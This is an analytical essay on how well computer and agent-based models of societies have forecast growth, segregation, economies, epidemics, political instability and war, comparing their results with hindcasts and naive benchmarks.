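The same problem appears in the small example if observers don't know whether the resource began at 1,000 or 2,000 units. In decade 3 the two possible populations are 167 and 193, within 20 percent of each other. They don't differ clearly until decade 4 (153 and 213), when the smaller one is already falling. Their rates of change differ clearly sooner, but real rates are erratic. On human welfare, the rapid-technology scenario counted as closest because its rate of change was 40 percent off, while two others narrowly failed at 62 and 67 percent. Herrington warns that another year's data could reverse that result.

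Her figures also show that food per person in all four scenarios moved in the opposite direction from the real data over the latest five-year period. She didn't compare the model with a naive benchmark, such as continued growth at the recent rate, which might have matched many of the data just as well without predicting any collapse.

In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) used a computer to adjust up to 35 of the model's numbers to fit data from about the last 50 years. This reduced the overall error by 18 percent compared with the standard run. In the adjusted model, collapse comes between 2024 and 2030 from lack of resources, and pollution peaks about 50 years later than in the standard run.

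The study held back no data to test the new numbers, so the better fit is a hindcast. It also shows signs of overfitting. The best-fitting share of working-age people in the labour force was 102 percent, which is impossible. The fit worsened for food and resources, and the error for human welfare doubled. For food, Nebel and colleagues compared yearly growth rates, and the adjusted model's typical error was 1.11 times the average growth rate. A forecast of no change in food per person would have had an error equal to the average growth rate if real growth had been steady, and somewhat larger if it had not. The adjusted model therefore predicted food little or no better than even this simple forecast.

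Nebel and colleagues thought that falling figures for human welfare and education and a rise in the death rate around 2020 might be early signs of the collapse. The pandemic is a more obvious explanation, and World3 doesn't include epidemics. Nebel and colleagues also warn that the model's relationships are valid only while growth lasts, because a collapse would change how people behave. In January 2026 a guest post on the blog The Seneca Effect, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, compared the recalibrated curve with world production of motor vehicles. One industry is a poor measure of the world economy, since car sales can fall while other output grows.

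A recent review, summarised in ICREA's *50 years after the Limits to Growth report*, supports the book's broader argument by finding growing evidence that endless growth is incompatible with the planet's wellbeing. That conclusion could be right even if World3 is wrong about the cause and timing of a collapse. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) argues that choosing the scenarios was itself a way of ranking possible futures, because every path that relied on growth, capitalist or socialist, ended in collapse.

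### Other models of the world

*Groping in the Dark* (Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann, 1982) compared the seven global models that researchers had completed by then. One, by Mihajlo Mesarovic and Eduard Pestel, divided the world into ten regions and let users enter policy decisions as it ran. In one run, delaying a population policy in South Asia by five years barely changed the total population but led to as many as 150 million more child deaths.

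The Latin American World Model, built at the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina, was a direct response to World3. The Bariloche team objected that two-thirds of humanity already lived with the hunger and poverty that World3's MIT team placed in the future. Their model allocated labour and capital so as to raise life expectancy as far as possible. It projected that if governments adopted its priorities from 1980, Latin America could meet everyone's basic needs by the early 1990s and Africa by 2008, though Asia would still lack enough food and housing. Governments did not adopt them, so the forecast can't be checked against what happened. The Bariloche team had also decided beforehand that resources and pollution would not be serious obstacles and left both out of the computer model, whereas the MIT team had assumed that limits existed.

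The modellers at the 1978 conference behind *Groping in the Dark* agreed that nobody should expect precise predictions from computer models of society, and that their models were worst at representing the political and social forces they considered most important for the future. A team led by Karl Deutsch and Stuart Bremer in West Berlin built GLOBUS to represent these forces better. It simulated 25 countries whose governments set budgets, traded, and reacted to domestic unrest and to one another's hostility. The team published it in 1987 and ran it forward to 2010 with a fixed list of countries, including East Germany, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union, which had all ceased to exist by 1993.

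## Simulating societies of rule-following agents

World3 treated humanity as one average population. An agent-based model instead simulates people, households or firms one at a time. The modeller writes rules for these agents, and what each one does changes the situation that the others face. A typical model works like this:

1. Create the agents and give each one its traits and a location.
2. Pick an agent and check its surroundings.
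3. Apply the rule that decides what it does, such as moving house or hiring a worker.
4. Update the surroundings and go on to the next agent.
5. When every agent has had a turn, record the totals and start another round.

Most models include some chance, so the modeller runs the whole simulation many times and reports the average or the range.

### Schelling's segregated neighbourhoods

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out one of the best-known examples by hand. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), he asked what happens when people have only a mild preference for neighbours like themselves.

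In a small version of the model, fourteen people of two types, A and B, live in a row. Each person's neighbours are the two people on each side, or fewer near the ends, and everyone wants at least half of their neighbours to be of their own type. In order from left to right, each unhappy person squeezes in at the nearest spot that meets this demand.

| | Row | Unhappy people | Neighbours of the same type |
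|---|---|---:|---:|
| Start | A A A B A B B A B A A B B B | 5 | 48% |
| After one move | A A A A B B B A B A A B B B | 3 | 56% |
| After two moves | A A A A B B B B A A A B B B | 0 | 64% |

The first unhappy person is the B in fourth place, who has only one B among four neighbours. Moving one place to the right gives her two and also satisfies the A she moves past. The next unhappy person, the A in eighth place, also moves one place to the right. Everyone is then content and living in a solid block, although nobody wanted to live in one.

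Schelling placed 70 people of two types in a row and counted the four nearest people on each side as a person's neighbours. At the start, 26 people were unhappy. After two rounds of moves, the row had formed six solid blocks. On average, 81.5 percent of a person's neighbours were now of the same type, although nobody had asked for more than half. Thirty people had no neighbours of the other type. If the two types had alternated along the row, everyone would have been content from the start. Counters on a board of 208 squares separated in a similar way.

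He also found that when one type became rarer, its blocks grew larger. Few places had enough of the minority by chance to attract others, so the whole minority gathered in those few.

Epstein and Axtell later called this way of explaining a pattern "growing" it. If simple rules produce segregation in a simulation, they are sufficient to cause it, but they may not be what caused it in any real city. Landlords who turn away one group can create the same pattern, and so can income differences that put one group in the cheaper streets. A map of the city looks much the same in each case, so telling the causes apart takes other evidence, such as records of who applied for which homes and who was refused.

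Schelling himself warned that one can't usually infer people's motives from the overall pattern, and he suggested that organised discrimination and economic differences might deserve more attention than the process he was studying. The research note *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do" with how racial segregation arose in America.

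### From Sugarscape to a real valley

Schelling's agents only moved house. In *Growing Artificial Societies*, Epstein and Axtell gave theirs a simple economy called Sugarscape. The agents live on a grid where sugar grows, with two rich areas and poorer land between them. They differ in how far they can see and how much sugar they burn, and they die if they run out. On its turn, each agent looks along the four directions of the grid, goes to the free square with the most sugar, and eats or stores what it finds.

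With these rules, a few agents become much richer than the rest. Epstein and Axtell then added reproduction, trade, disease and fighting. Sugarscape was an illustration, and they did not fit it to any actual society, so its unequal distribution of sugar is not a forecast.

The Artificial Anasazi model used a real landscape, the 96-square-kilometre Long House Valley in Arizona. Farmers whom archaeologists call the Anasazi, ancestors of today's Pueblo peoples, lived there until about 1300. Researchers have used tree rings, pollen and soil deposits to estimate how much maize each hectare could have produced each year. The remains of houses give a rough count of households.

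*Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi* (Axtell, Epstein and colleagues, 2002) simulated the valley from the year 800. Each agent was a household of five that needed 800 kilograms of maize a year and could store enough for two years. If its stores and expected harvest were too small, it moved to the nearest free plot that could feed it, or left the valley if there was none. When a daughter grew up, she started a new household.

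An earlier version had followed the ups and downs of the population but had far too many people in it. When the team changed the households' traits to reduce the number, the population collapsed too soon. They then let households differ in lifespan and fertility, and searched for the values of eight numbers that brought the simulation closest to the archaeological record. If $X^s_t$ is the simulated number of households in year $t$ and $X^h_t$ is the archaeologists' estimate, one of the quantities they minimised was

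$$\sum_t \left|X^s_t-X^h_t\right|$$

The best settings cut harvests to about 60 percent of the original figure and made them much more variable. A large cut is plausible, because farmers lose part of a crop to rodents, insects and mildew and keep some for seed. But the team chose the exact values because they fitted the past data, so the result is a hindcast.

The tuned model's population followed the record closely, though it was too low for the first 200 years and somewhat too high just after 1100. Simulated settlements also moved gradually north, as the real ones had. The northward shift is better evidence for the model than the population curve is, because the team had not tuned the model to match locations.

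The model's main failure came at the end of the simulated period. Diamond (2002) pointed out in *Life with the artificial Anasazi* that the real valley was empty by 1300, when the model predicted that it could still support people. Axtell and colleagues inferred from this that the last inhabitants left for social reasons, or that disease had killed many of them. Either explanation could be true, but the model may also have overestimated how many people the land could support. A modeller who attributes a failed prediction to something outside the model can no longer count that prediction as a test of the model.

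In *Understanding Artificial Anasazi* (2009), Janssen rebuilt the model and compared it with a much simpler rule, which set the population equal to the number of households the land could feed. Simulating the households' behaviour improved the fit only modestly. Most of the fit came from two parameters that adjusted how many people the land could support.

### Many rules, one pattern

Gunaratne and Garibay (2020), in *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior*, studied the Anasazi model's rule for choosing a new plot. They used a computer to generate alternative rules from nine possible considerations, such as soil quality and the presence of neighbours, then keep and recombine the ones that best matched the household counts. They ran this search 20 times. The table shows some of the best-scoring rules and the original. A lower score means a closer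 match.

| Rule for choosing a new plot | Best error score |
|---|---:|
| The nearest (original rule, from earlier tuning) | 733.6 |
| The farthest | 728.3 |
| One in a different zone of the valley | 715.5 |
| The one with the highest yield last year | 714.2 |
| The one with the best soil | 706.3 |
| A mixture of six considerations | 687.1 |

Households that moved as far as possible matched the record about as well as households that moved as little as possible. The differences between the simple rules are also within the range of chance variation, since "the farthest" had the best score in two of the searches and scored 752.5 in the other. Anyone who had tried only one of these rules could have reported a good fit and concluded that the Anasazi behaved that way.

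Gunaratne and Garibay did separate some of the rules. They ran each rule 100 times, with small random changes to the model's other numbers. Rules that favoured good soil, alone or combined with nearby neighbours or a change of zone, had clearly smaller errors than the nearest-plot rule. Their conclusion that the original assumption was false seems too strong, because they used the same household counts to find and test the new rules, and did not check whether those rules put settlements in the right places. Data from a second valley would be a better test.

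### Forecasting economies agent by agent

Economists tried fitting such models to real data early on. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), a review of the field, credits Barbara Bergmann with the first one, a 1974 model that reproduced US statistics from 1967 to 1970. The field began to develop only about 30 years later, and its early results were mostly theoretical. Modellers were content to reproduce general features of economies, such as booms and crashes, and critics objected that a model with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce almost anything.

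Poledna, Miess and colleagues (*Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, 2023) responded by taking most of their numbers directly from official statistics and then testing the forecasts. Their model of Austria has an agent for each of about 8.9 million people, along with firms in 62 industries, a government and a bank. Firms set prices and output by rules of thumb, and search for workers and customers. The team set the model to match the economy in each of 39 quarters from 2010 to 2019, ran it forward 500 times from each, and averaged the runs.

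The table compares its forecasts of total output (GDP) with those of an autoregression and of a standard DSGE model.

| Quarters ahead | Autoregression's typical error (RMSE, roughly percent) | Skill of agent-based model | Skill of DSGE model |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 1.26 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| 8 | 2.12 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| 12 | 2.89 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The simulation of a whole country predicted GDP about as well as a one-line equation did. This may be partly because its agents use the same kind of equation to form their expectations of growth and inflation.

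Poledna and colleagues also compared the model with a vector autoregression, which predicts several quantities together from their past values. The agent-based model's error for GDP three years ahead was 49 percent smaller, but the vector autoregression was an easy benchmark to beat, since its error was twice that of the simple autoregression. Even the 49 percent difference was not statistically significant, because forecasts that overlap in time provide much less independent evidence than the same number of forecasts that don't overlap.

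The team also made these forecasts after the fact, using final, revised statistics. The detailed tables of trade between Austrian industries appear four or five years late. The test period contained no shock on the scale of 2008 or 2020. An agent-based model is most likely to be useful in such a shock, when the past behaviour of GDP is a poor guide and it matters which industries have closed.

In May 2020, early in the pandemic, Anton Pichler, Doyne Farmer and colleagues at Oxford forecast that British output in the second quarter would be 21.5 percent below its level at the end of 2019. The official estimate of the fall was later 22.1 percent. Outside forecasters had typically expected about 17 percent, and a Bank of England scenario implied close to 30. The Oxford model simulated industries rather than individual people. In the model, lockdown closed some industries directly, and others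 then ran short of supplies or customers. The group had asked industry analysts which supplies each industry could not do without, so a simulated steel mill would stop without iron ore but not without restaurant meals.

This was an advance forecast of an extraordinary event, and it was very accurate. But it covered only one quarter, and it was made when that quarter was more than half over and the lockdown was already in force. The group did not have to predict the epidemic or the government's response, which had made most forecasts from a few months earlier wrong.

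In 2024 *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, by Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, added housing and more varied households to the Austrian model and applied it to all 38 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The extended model forecast better than both the earlier model and an autoregression. This is stronger evidence than the Austrian results alone, though success was uneven. In an example for Austria from 2015 to 2018, the extended model did well on consumption but, like every other model they tried, failed on investment.

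The Bank of Canada introduced its own version in *CANVAS* (2022). In the bank's tests, it was competitive with a vector autoregression and a DSGE model. At the time, the bank still relied mainly on two conventional models for its projections. *BeforeIT.jl* (2025) describes a fast, open version of Poledna's model that makes the results easier for outsiders to check.

Being competitive with standard models is a modest achievement. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) notes that economic forecasts have improved only slightly over several decades, and that DSGE models have been no more accurate than simple benchmarks beyond one quarter ahead. An agent-based model can, however, forecast separate industries and show who gains or loses from a policy, though its accuracy on GDP is little evidence that those details are right.

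### Epidemics and changing behaviour

The most influential agent-based forecast came from Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London. Their model placed simulated people in households, schools and workplaces, where they could infect one another. On March 16, 2020, the team published a projection that COVID would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything. If Britain isolated the sick, quarantined their households and kept older people apart from others, deaths would fall to about 250,000, and hospitals would still be overwhelmed. Much stricter measures could keep deaths far lower, but only if they stayed in force most of the time until a vaccine arrived.

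The first figure depends less on the simulated schools and offices than one might think. Suppose each infected person would infect $R_0$ others at the start of the epidemic, and people mix at random. If $z$ is the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, a person escapes infection with probability $e^{-R_0z}$, so

$$z=1-e^{-R_0z}$$

The Imperial team's main assumption was an $R_0$ of 2.4, which gives $z=0.88$. They also assumed that about 0.9 percent of infected people would die. For a population of 65 million, that makes

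$$65{,}000{,}000\times0.88\times0.009\approx515{,}000$$

deaths. The match with 510,000 is partly luck, because the full model had only 81 percent of people infected. But the total comes mainly from two assumptions about the disease. The agents matter more for comparing measures, since a formula with random mixing can't estimate the effect of closing schools.

The projection of 510,000 deaths assumed no controls and no change in people's behaviour, which the team had described as unlikely. Many people later treated it as a failed forecast, but its condition was never met. Britain went into lockdown a week after the projection was published, and many people had already begun to stay at home. The projection had helped to change the government's policy, and so helped to make its own condition false. Later events did not match the stricter scenarios either, because the government lifted and reimposed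 restrictions on a different timetable. The United Kingdom's death toll, which passed 100,000 in January 2021, therefore neither confirms nor refutes any of the main projections.

Short-range forecasts are easier to score because behaviour and policy have less time to change. From 2020 a public hub collected weekly forecasts of US COVID deaths from dozens of teams, few of which used agent-based models. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*, Estee Cramer, Evan Ray and colleagues (2022) found that a forecast combining the teams' predictions was the most consistently accurate. They also found that forecasts for 20 weeks ahead had three to five times the error of forecasts for one week ahead.

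### Testing researchers on invented societies

When a model of a real society fails, it is hard to tell why, because nobody knows the society's true rules. DARPA, the Pentagon agency that had once paid Simulmatics to work in Vietnam, tried to get around this problem by testing researchers on simulated societies. In its *Ground Truth* programme, four teams built artificial worlds and kept the rules secret. The worlds covered life in a city, a financial system, a disaster and a conflict between countries. Other teams could collect data from these worlds, question the inhabitants and run experiments. They then had to work out what caused what, predict what would happen next and recommend actions to reach a goal.

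*What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* (Naugle, Krofcheck et al., 2022) reported the results for the two research teams that completed all three tasks, one led by the University of Chicago and the other by Johns Hopkins University. Each team worked on every simulated world three times, usually with more complicated rules and more data each time.

| Measure | Worst result | Best result |
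|---|---:|---:|
| Proposed causal links that were real | 0% | 43% |
| Real causal links that the team found | 0% | 27% |
| Predictions within the acceptable range | 4% | 75% |
| Recommendations within the acceptable range | 25% | 100% |

In the 18 sets of predictions that the organisers could score, an average of about 27 percent of predictions fell within the acceptable range. The average for recommendations was about 65 percent. These averages are rough because the questions and acceptable ranges differed between worlds. The published scores also include no naive benchmark, such as the result of choosing actions at random, so the recommendations may have scored higher simply because the task was easier.

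The researchers had expected more data to help. A third team, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, tested this by applying its methods first to the data the other two had gathered and then to everything the simulations had produced. With the full data, the team identified causes at least as well as it had with the smaller set in the disaster and the conflict, but worse in the financial system. Across the programme, Naugle and colleagues found no significant relationship between the amount of data a team collected and its prediction scores. But with so few teams and worlds, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

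Teams that understood the causes better did not clearly predict better either. The researchers said this was because their prediction programs had made little use of what they had learned about causes. They may also have found too few of the real causal links for the knowledge to be useful.

An invented society is in some ways harder to study than a real one, because much of what researchers know about how people live may be useless in a world whose rules a programmer made up. But the inhabitants of these worlds followed fixed rules, and researchers could repeat experiments on them that nobody could carry out on a real population.

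## Forecasting war, revolt and political bargaining

In the late 1950s the political scientist Harold Guetzkow and colleagues at Northwestern University began work on the Inter-Nation Simulation, in which people played the leaders of imaginary countries. The players decided how much to spend on consumption, investment and defence, and how to treat their neighbours. Fixed rules then determined the consequences.

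In the summer of 1961 a team used the simulation to restage the July 1914 crisis, as Hermann and Hermann (1967) describe in *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I*. Students received disguised versions of the real diplomatic messages and sketches of the real officials' personalities. Near the end of one run, a messenger seems to have told several players that their crisis looked like 1914, so knowledge of the outcome may have leaked into this hindcast too.

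The team ran only two trials, as a pilot. Thorson (1974), in *The Inter-Nation Simulation Project*, pointed out a more basic problem. If the real chance of war in 1914 was only 30 percent, an accurate simulation should usually end in peace. Two runs would produce no war 49 percent of the time, one war 42 percent and two wars 9 percent, so no result could have been strong evidence against the simulation.

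Bremer (1970), in *National and International Systems*, replaced the human players of the Inter-Nation Simulation with programmed rules and ran 24 invented worlds of five countries each. He then checked whether countries' traits and behaviour were linked in the same ways as among real countries. The programmed version matched about two-thirds of the real relationships, and the version with human players matched just under half. These were general patterns rather than forecasts of particular wars. If one round stood for a year, the simulated countries changed much faster than real Western ones had. The fit was better if a round stood for a decade, but with the length of a round so uncertain, the model couldn't predict when a war would start. Thorson noted that nobody had validated the Inter-Nation Simulation well enough for governments to rely on it.

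### Project Camelot

In 1964 the US Army's research office at American University in Washington began planning Project Camelot, a study of why revolutions and guerrilla wars break out. The office wanted to build a model that could "predict and influence politically significant aspects of social change" in developing countries, according to its project description, reprinted in *Project Camelot and Chile* (1967). It planned to spend about $1.5 million a year for three or four years.

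*Counterinsurgency on Contract* (Rohde, 2007) describes the design. Researchers would first list the possible causes of revolt, separating long-standing conditions, such as deep social divisions, from the events that set off violence. They would test the list on 21 past conflicts, study five countries that seemed close to revolution, and finally try the model on one more country.

In the spring of 1965, the anthropologist Hugo Nutini approached scholars in Chile about Project Camelot and told them that the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, was paying for it. The sociologist Johan Galtung, who had turned down an invitation to join the project, had a document naming the Army as sponsor and showed it to his Chilean colleagues. Left-wing and right-wing Chilean newspapers denounced the project as a Pentagon plot, and the American ambassador demanded an explanation from Washington.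 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, cancelled Camelot on July 8, hours before a congressional inquiry was due to open.

Rohde attributes Camelot's cancellation mainly to a struggle between the State Department and the Pentagon. The State Department resented the Pentagon's growing role in foreign policy and used the scandal to demand control over research abroad. It won the right to review such projects but rejected only six of the first 284. Camelot had made no predictions before it was cancelled, so inaccurate forecasts were not the reason.

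In the early 1960s a CIA officer, Clotworthy, proposed giving every country a "stability index" in *Some Far-Out Thoughts on Computers*. Analysts would score each incoming report as good, bad or neutral for a government's stability, and a computer would add up the scores to produce a daily map of political stability around the world. He also imagined the CIA discovering that Yugoslavs drank more plum brandy when their leader, Tito, was less popular. He wrote that the CIA would have to keep this secret, or Tito could publish false brandy figures.

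From the late 1960s to the early 1980s, American political scientists and programmers built a working Crisis Early Warning and Monitoring System. Its designers hoped it would forecast conflicts earlier and more accurately than human analysts, according to the Gerald R. Ford School of Public Policy's summary of Rohde's later research (2018).

### Slow-moving risks

The US government set up the State Failure Task Force in 1994 and later renamed it the Political Instability Task Force. It based its forecasts mainly on conditions that change slowly. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes the task force's best-known model, which the CIA funded. The model forecasts two years ahead whether a stable country will suffer a civil war, a collapse of government or democracy, or mass killing by the state.

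The team found 141 such episodes between 1955 and 2003, of which 117 had usable data. They matched each one with three countries in the same region that were stable at the time, and looked for the traits that best separated the two groups. They tried many and kept four. Each trait multiplies a country's odds of instability, as the table shows.

| Trait | Compared with | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---:|
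| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 36.9 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | Full autocracy | 6.2 |
| Partial autocracy | Full autocracy | 6.4 |
| Full democracy | Full autocracy | 2.7 (could be chance) |
| Armed conflict in four or more neighbouring countries | Fewer | 22.0 |
| High infant mortality (75th percentile) | Low (25th percentile) | 6.6 |
| Official discrimination against a minority | None | 1.9 |

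Factionalism here means politics dominated by hostile blocs that refuse to compromise. James Vreeland objected that the people who coded factionalism had counted low-level violence as a sign of it, so the model might be using violence to predict violence. When the team added separate measures of unrest to the model, the effect of factionalism hardly changed.

Instability can remain unlikely even when the multiplier is large. If a full autocracy's odds of instability are 1 to 1,000, those of an otherwise identical partial democracy with factionalism are about 37 to 1,000, a probability of 3.6 percent. The multiplier is also uncertain, since the data are compatible with values from about 14 to 101.

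The model built by Goldstone and colleagues correctly classified 80.3 percent of the countries that became unstable and 81.8 percent of those that stayed stable. The United States Institute of Peace told policymakers in a report that certain models had a "demonstrated accuracy of over 80 percent" in identifying crises early. But the Goldstone model's percentages were hindcasts, obtained from the same cases used to build it. The sample also had one unstable country for every three stable ones, while the real-world ratio is closer to one in fifty.

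### Counting the false alarms

Suppose there are 160 countries and three become unstable each year. A model catches 80 percent of those three and correctly clears 80 percent of the other 157. In an average year it produces these results:

| | Becomes unstable | Stays stable | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alarm | 2.4 | 31.4 | 33.8 |
| No alarm | 0.6 | 125.6 | 126.2 |
| Total | 3 | 157 | 160 |

Applied to the real world over ten years, the model would catch 24 crises, miss six and raise 314 false alarms, so only 7 percent of its alarms would be correct. In the Task Force's sample, about 94 of the model's 158 alarms, or 59 percent, were correct. The model is about equally good at telling countries heading for crisis from stable ones in both settings, but the real world has far more stable countries to misclassify.

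In general, if $b$ is the base rate, $s$ the share of crises caught and $c$ the share of stable countries cleared, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{sb}{sb+(1-c)(1-b)}$$

For half of its alarms to be correct while it still caught 80 percent of crises, the model would have to correctly identify 98.5 percent of stable countries. A forecaster who never predicted instability would be right about 98 percent of countries, compared with the model's 80 percent, but would miss every crisis.

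The alarms are still informative. The base rate is 1.9 percent, so a country with an alarm has almost four times the average risk, and about 15 times the risk of a country without one. If a government has enough analysts to study only 34 countries, the model's list will include 2.4 of the year's three crises on average, compared with 0.6 for 34 countries picked at random. A government could reasonably use the list to assign analysts, but an alarm is a poor reason to send troops. Even if a response always prevented the crisis, responding to every alarm would be worthwhile only if a crisis were at least 14 times as bad as a response.

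The phrase "80 percent accuracy" can also refer to a measure called AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen country that became unstable than to a randomly chosen one that did not. Slides by the consultancy Parus Analytics report an AUC of roughly 80 percent for the Task Force's forecasts. A coin toss would score 50 percent. A model can score well without specifying how many alarms to raise, and the score does not show how many would be false.

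### A test that flattered the model

Goldstone and colleagues also tested how well an analyst could have forecast instability in each year from 1995 to 2004 using a model estimated only from earlier data. Unlike the matched sample, this test included every eligible country, so it had a realistic base rate. Of the 1,246 cases, each one country in one year, 21 led to instability.

But the team had chosen the four variables and the method of classifying governments after studying data up to 2003. An analyst in 1994 would not have known which variables to use. Re-estimating the multipliers each year removes only part of this hindsight.

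Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, tested the model over a longer period and found that its performance varied greatly. It performed best in 1995–2004, the period the team had used to test it, and relatively poorly in later years. The choice of variables may have fitted that decade too closely, or the causes of instability may have changed. Bowlsby and colleagues favour the second explanation and found similar problems in models of armed conflict and nonviolent uprisings.

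The Arab uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010 are an obvious example of such a change. They threatened several long-lived autocracies, the type of government the model rated safest. Its variable for dangerous neighbours counted countries with armed conflicts, so it could not capture peaceful protests that inspired crowds across a border. Yearly data on infant mortality could not show that a street vendor's death would set off a revolt within weeks. Yet Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings alone did not account for the model's decline.

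Simpler versions have kept appearing. In *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021) used only a country's type of government, its infant mortality and the number of years since it was last unstable. Governments can easily understand such a model's forecasts, but these inputs still change too slowly to predict the month of a crisis.

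### Coding the news

News reports offer faster warning. In 2007 DARPA began the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), which used software to turn millions of news stories into records of who did what to whom. For example, a report that police had fired on demonstrators would be recorded with the police as the source, an attack as the action and the demonstrators as the target. Forecasters add up these records by country and month, and estimate how particular combinations of threats, protests and attacks have preceded past crises.

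The first phase covered 29 countries in Asia and the Pacific and five kinds of trouble, including rebellion and international crisis. Sean O'Brien, who managed the programme, reported in 2010 that the best competing team had met a target of 80 percent accuracy on past events held back from the models. But a forecaster could be right month after month about a long-running insurgency, such as the one in the Philippines, by predicting that it would continue.

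News data are updated often, but because of their biases they are not always more accurate than data collected less often. If ten newspapers report the same clash, the software counts ten clashes unless it recognises the duplicates. Reporters also write more about a country once it seems to be in trouble, and a government that closes newspapers can make a worsening conflict look quieter.

Joy Rohde, the historian of Camelot, objects to the direction of this work. The publisher's summary of Rohde's *People of the Machine* describes systems in which correlation has replaced causality and prediction understanding. A correlation may be enough for a government deciding where to station diplomats, but not for one trying to prevent a war. The Task Force's model, for example, does not show that lowering infant mortality would prevent a civil war, though lowering it is worthwhile anyway.

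### New wars and continuing wars

Wars often last for years, so forecasting whether a country will be at war is much easier than forecasting whether a peaceful country will enter one. Imagine 100 countries, of which 20 are at war this year. Next year, 18 of those wars continue and two new ones begin. The naive benchmark "same as this year" is right about 96 countries:

| | At war next year | At peace next year |
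|---|---:|---:|
| At war this year | 18 | 2 |
| At peace this year | 2 | 78 |

It also predicts 18 of next year's 20 wars but misses the two new ones. A model scored on new and continuing wars together could therefore be 96 percent accurate without being able to predict a new war.

The Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS), run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, has published monthly conflict forecasts since 2018. The forecasts extend up to three years ahead, and some cover squares of land about 55 kilometres wide. Because they are published before the outcomes are known, anyone can check their accuracy, which was impossible with most earlier government systems.

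ViEWS has also organised competitions. In the first, research teams submitted forecasts in advance of how the number of deaths from fighting in Africa would change between October 2020 and March 2021. The organisers found that a combination of the entries was more accurate than the average entry, as with polls and epidemic forecasts. Beating the average entry is easier than beating a forecast of no change. Such a forecast would have missed the war that broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020, but it would have been close for the many countries where little changed.

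A later competition, covering July 2024 to June 2025, asked for probabilities of different death tolls. Its main measure, the continuous ranked probability score, rewards a forecaster for giving some probability to a rare disaster. If $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast and $y$ is the actual number of deaths, the score is

$$E|X-y|-\tfrac{1}{2}E|X-X'|$$

and lower is better. Take a region with a 10 percent chance of 1,000 deaths and a 90 percent chance of none. A forecaster who states exactly those probabilities scores 10 if nothing happens and 810 if the disaster comes, or 90 on average. A forecaster who always predicts no deaths scores 0 or 1,000, which averages 100. The first forecaster knows everything that anyone could know about the risk, but has a skill of only 0.10. If the chance of disaster were 1 percent, her skill would be 0.01. Small improvements over a naive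 benchmark are therefore the most that forecasters can expect where war is rare, and they need many forecasts to show that even these are not due to luck.

Long-range forecasts have fared badly so far. In 2013 Håvard Hegre, who later led ViEWS, and colleagues forecast that the share of countries with an internal armed conflict would fall from about 15 percent in 2009 to 7 percent in 2050, assuming that countries would keep becoming richer, healthier and better educated. The fall had not begun by 2024, when the Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving at least one government, the most in records going back to 1946. That count is higher than the number of countries affected, because many had several conflicts at once, and 2050 is still far away.

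### Bargaining by numbers

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, tried to predict what groups of politicians, officials or countries would decide. His model, which he developed from around 1980, needs three numbers for each participant: its preferred outcome on a scale from 0 to 100, its power, and its salience, meaning how much it cares about the issue. Experts on the country usually supply these numbers.

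When a government is deciding how much of a farm subsidy to abolish, for example, each participant's weight in the argument is their power multiplied by the issue's salience to them.

| Participant | Preferred cut | Power | Salience | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Farmers | 0% | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| Prime minister | 50% | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Finance ministry | 80% | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Consumers | 100% | 80 | 10% | 8 |

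A first forecast is the position of the weighted median, the participant at which the running total of weights passes half. The weights sum to 104, and the prime minister's weight takes the running total from 36 to 66, past the halfway mark of 52. The forecast is therefore the prime minister's position, a 50 percent cut.

The model then simulates bargaining. For each pair of participants, it estimates who would win a confrontation from the support each could expect. Others back the nearer position, and back it harder the more they prefer it. If $w_k$ is participant $k$'s weight and $x_k$ its preferred cut, its support for the ministry's position against the farmers' is

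$$w_k\,\frac{|x_k-0|-|x_k-80|}{100}$$

with a negative number meaning support for the farmers. The ministry gets 24 from itself, 6 from the prime minister and 6.4 from consumers, while the farmers have only their own 28.8. The ministry's chance of winning is therefore 36.4/65.2, or 56 percent. Participants who expect to lose a confrontation may offer concessions, which change the positions for the next round. The program stops when further bargaining seems unlikely to gain anyone much.

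The forecast depends heavily on the experts' numbers. If they put consumers' salience (how much consumers care) at 60 percent instead of 10, consumers' weight rises from 8 to 48, and the first forecast changes from a 50 percent cut to an 80 percent one.

Bueno de Mesquita's best-known success is a 1984 paper forecasting that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would hold power in Iran after Ayatollah Khomeini died. They became supreme leader and president, respectively, in 1989. The forecast was impressive, but it is a single case.

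The claim that the model is "90 percent accurate" comes largely from the CIA, which began testing a commercial version, Policon, in 1982. Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst, reported the results in the agency's internal journal in 1987. Policon's forecasts and the agency's traditional ones had both been right about 90 percent of the time, so by this measure the model did no better than the analysts whose knowledge it used.

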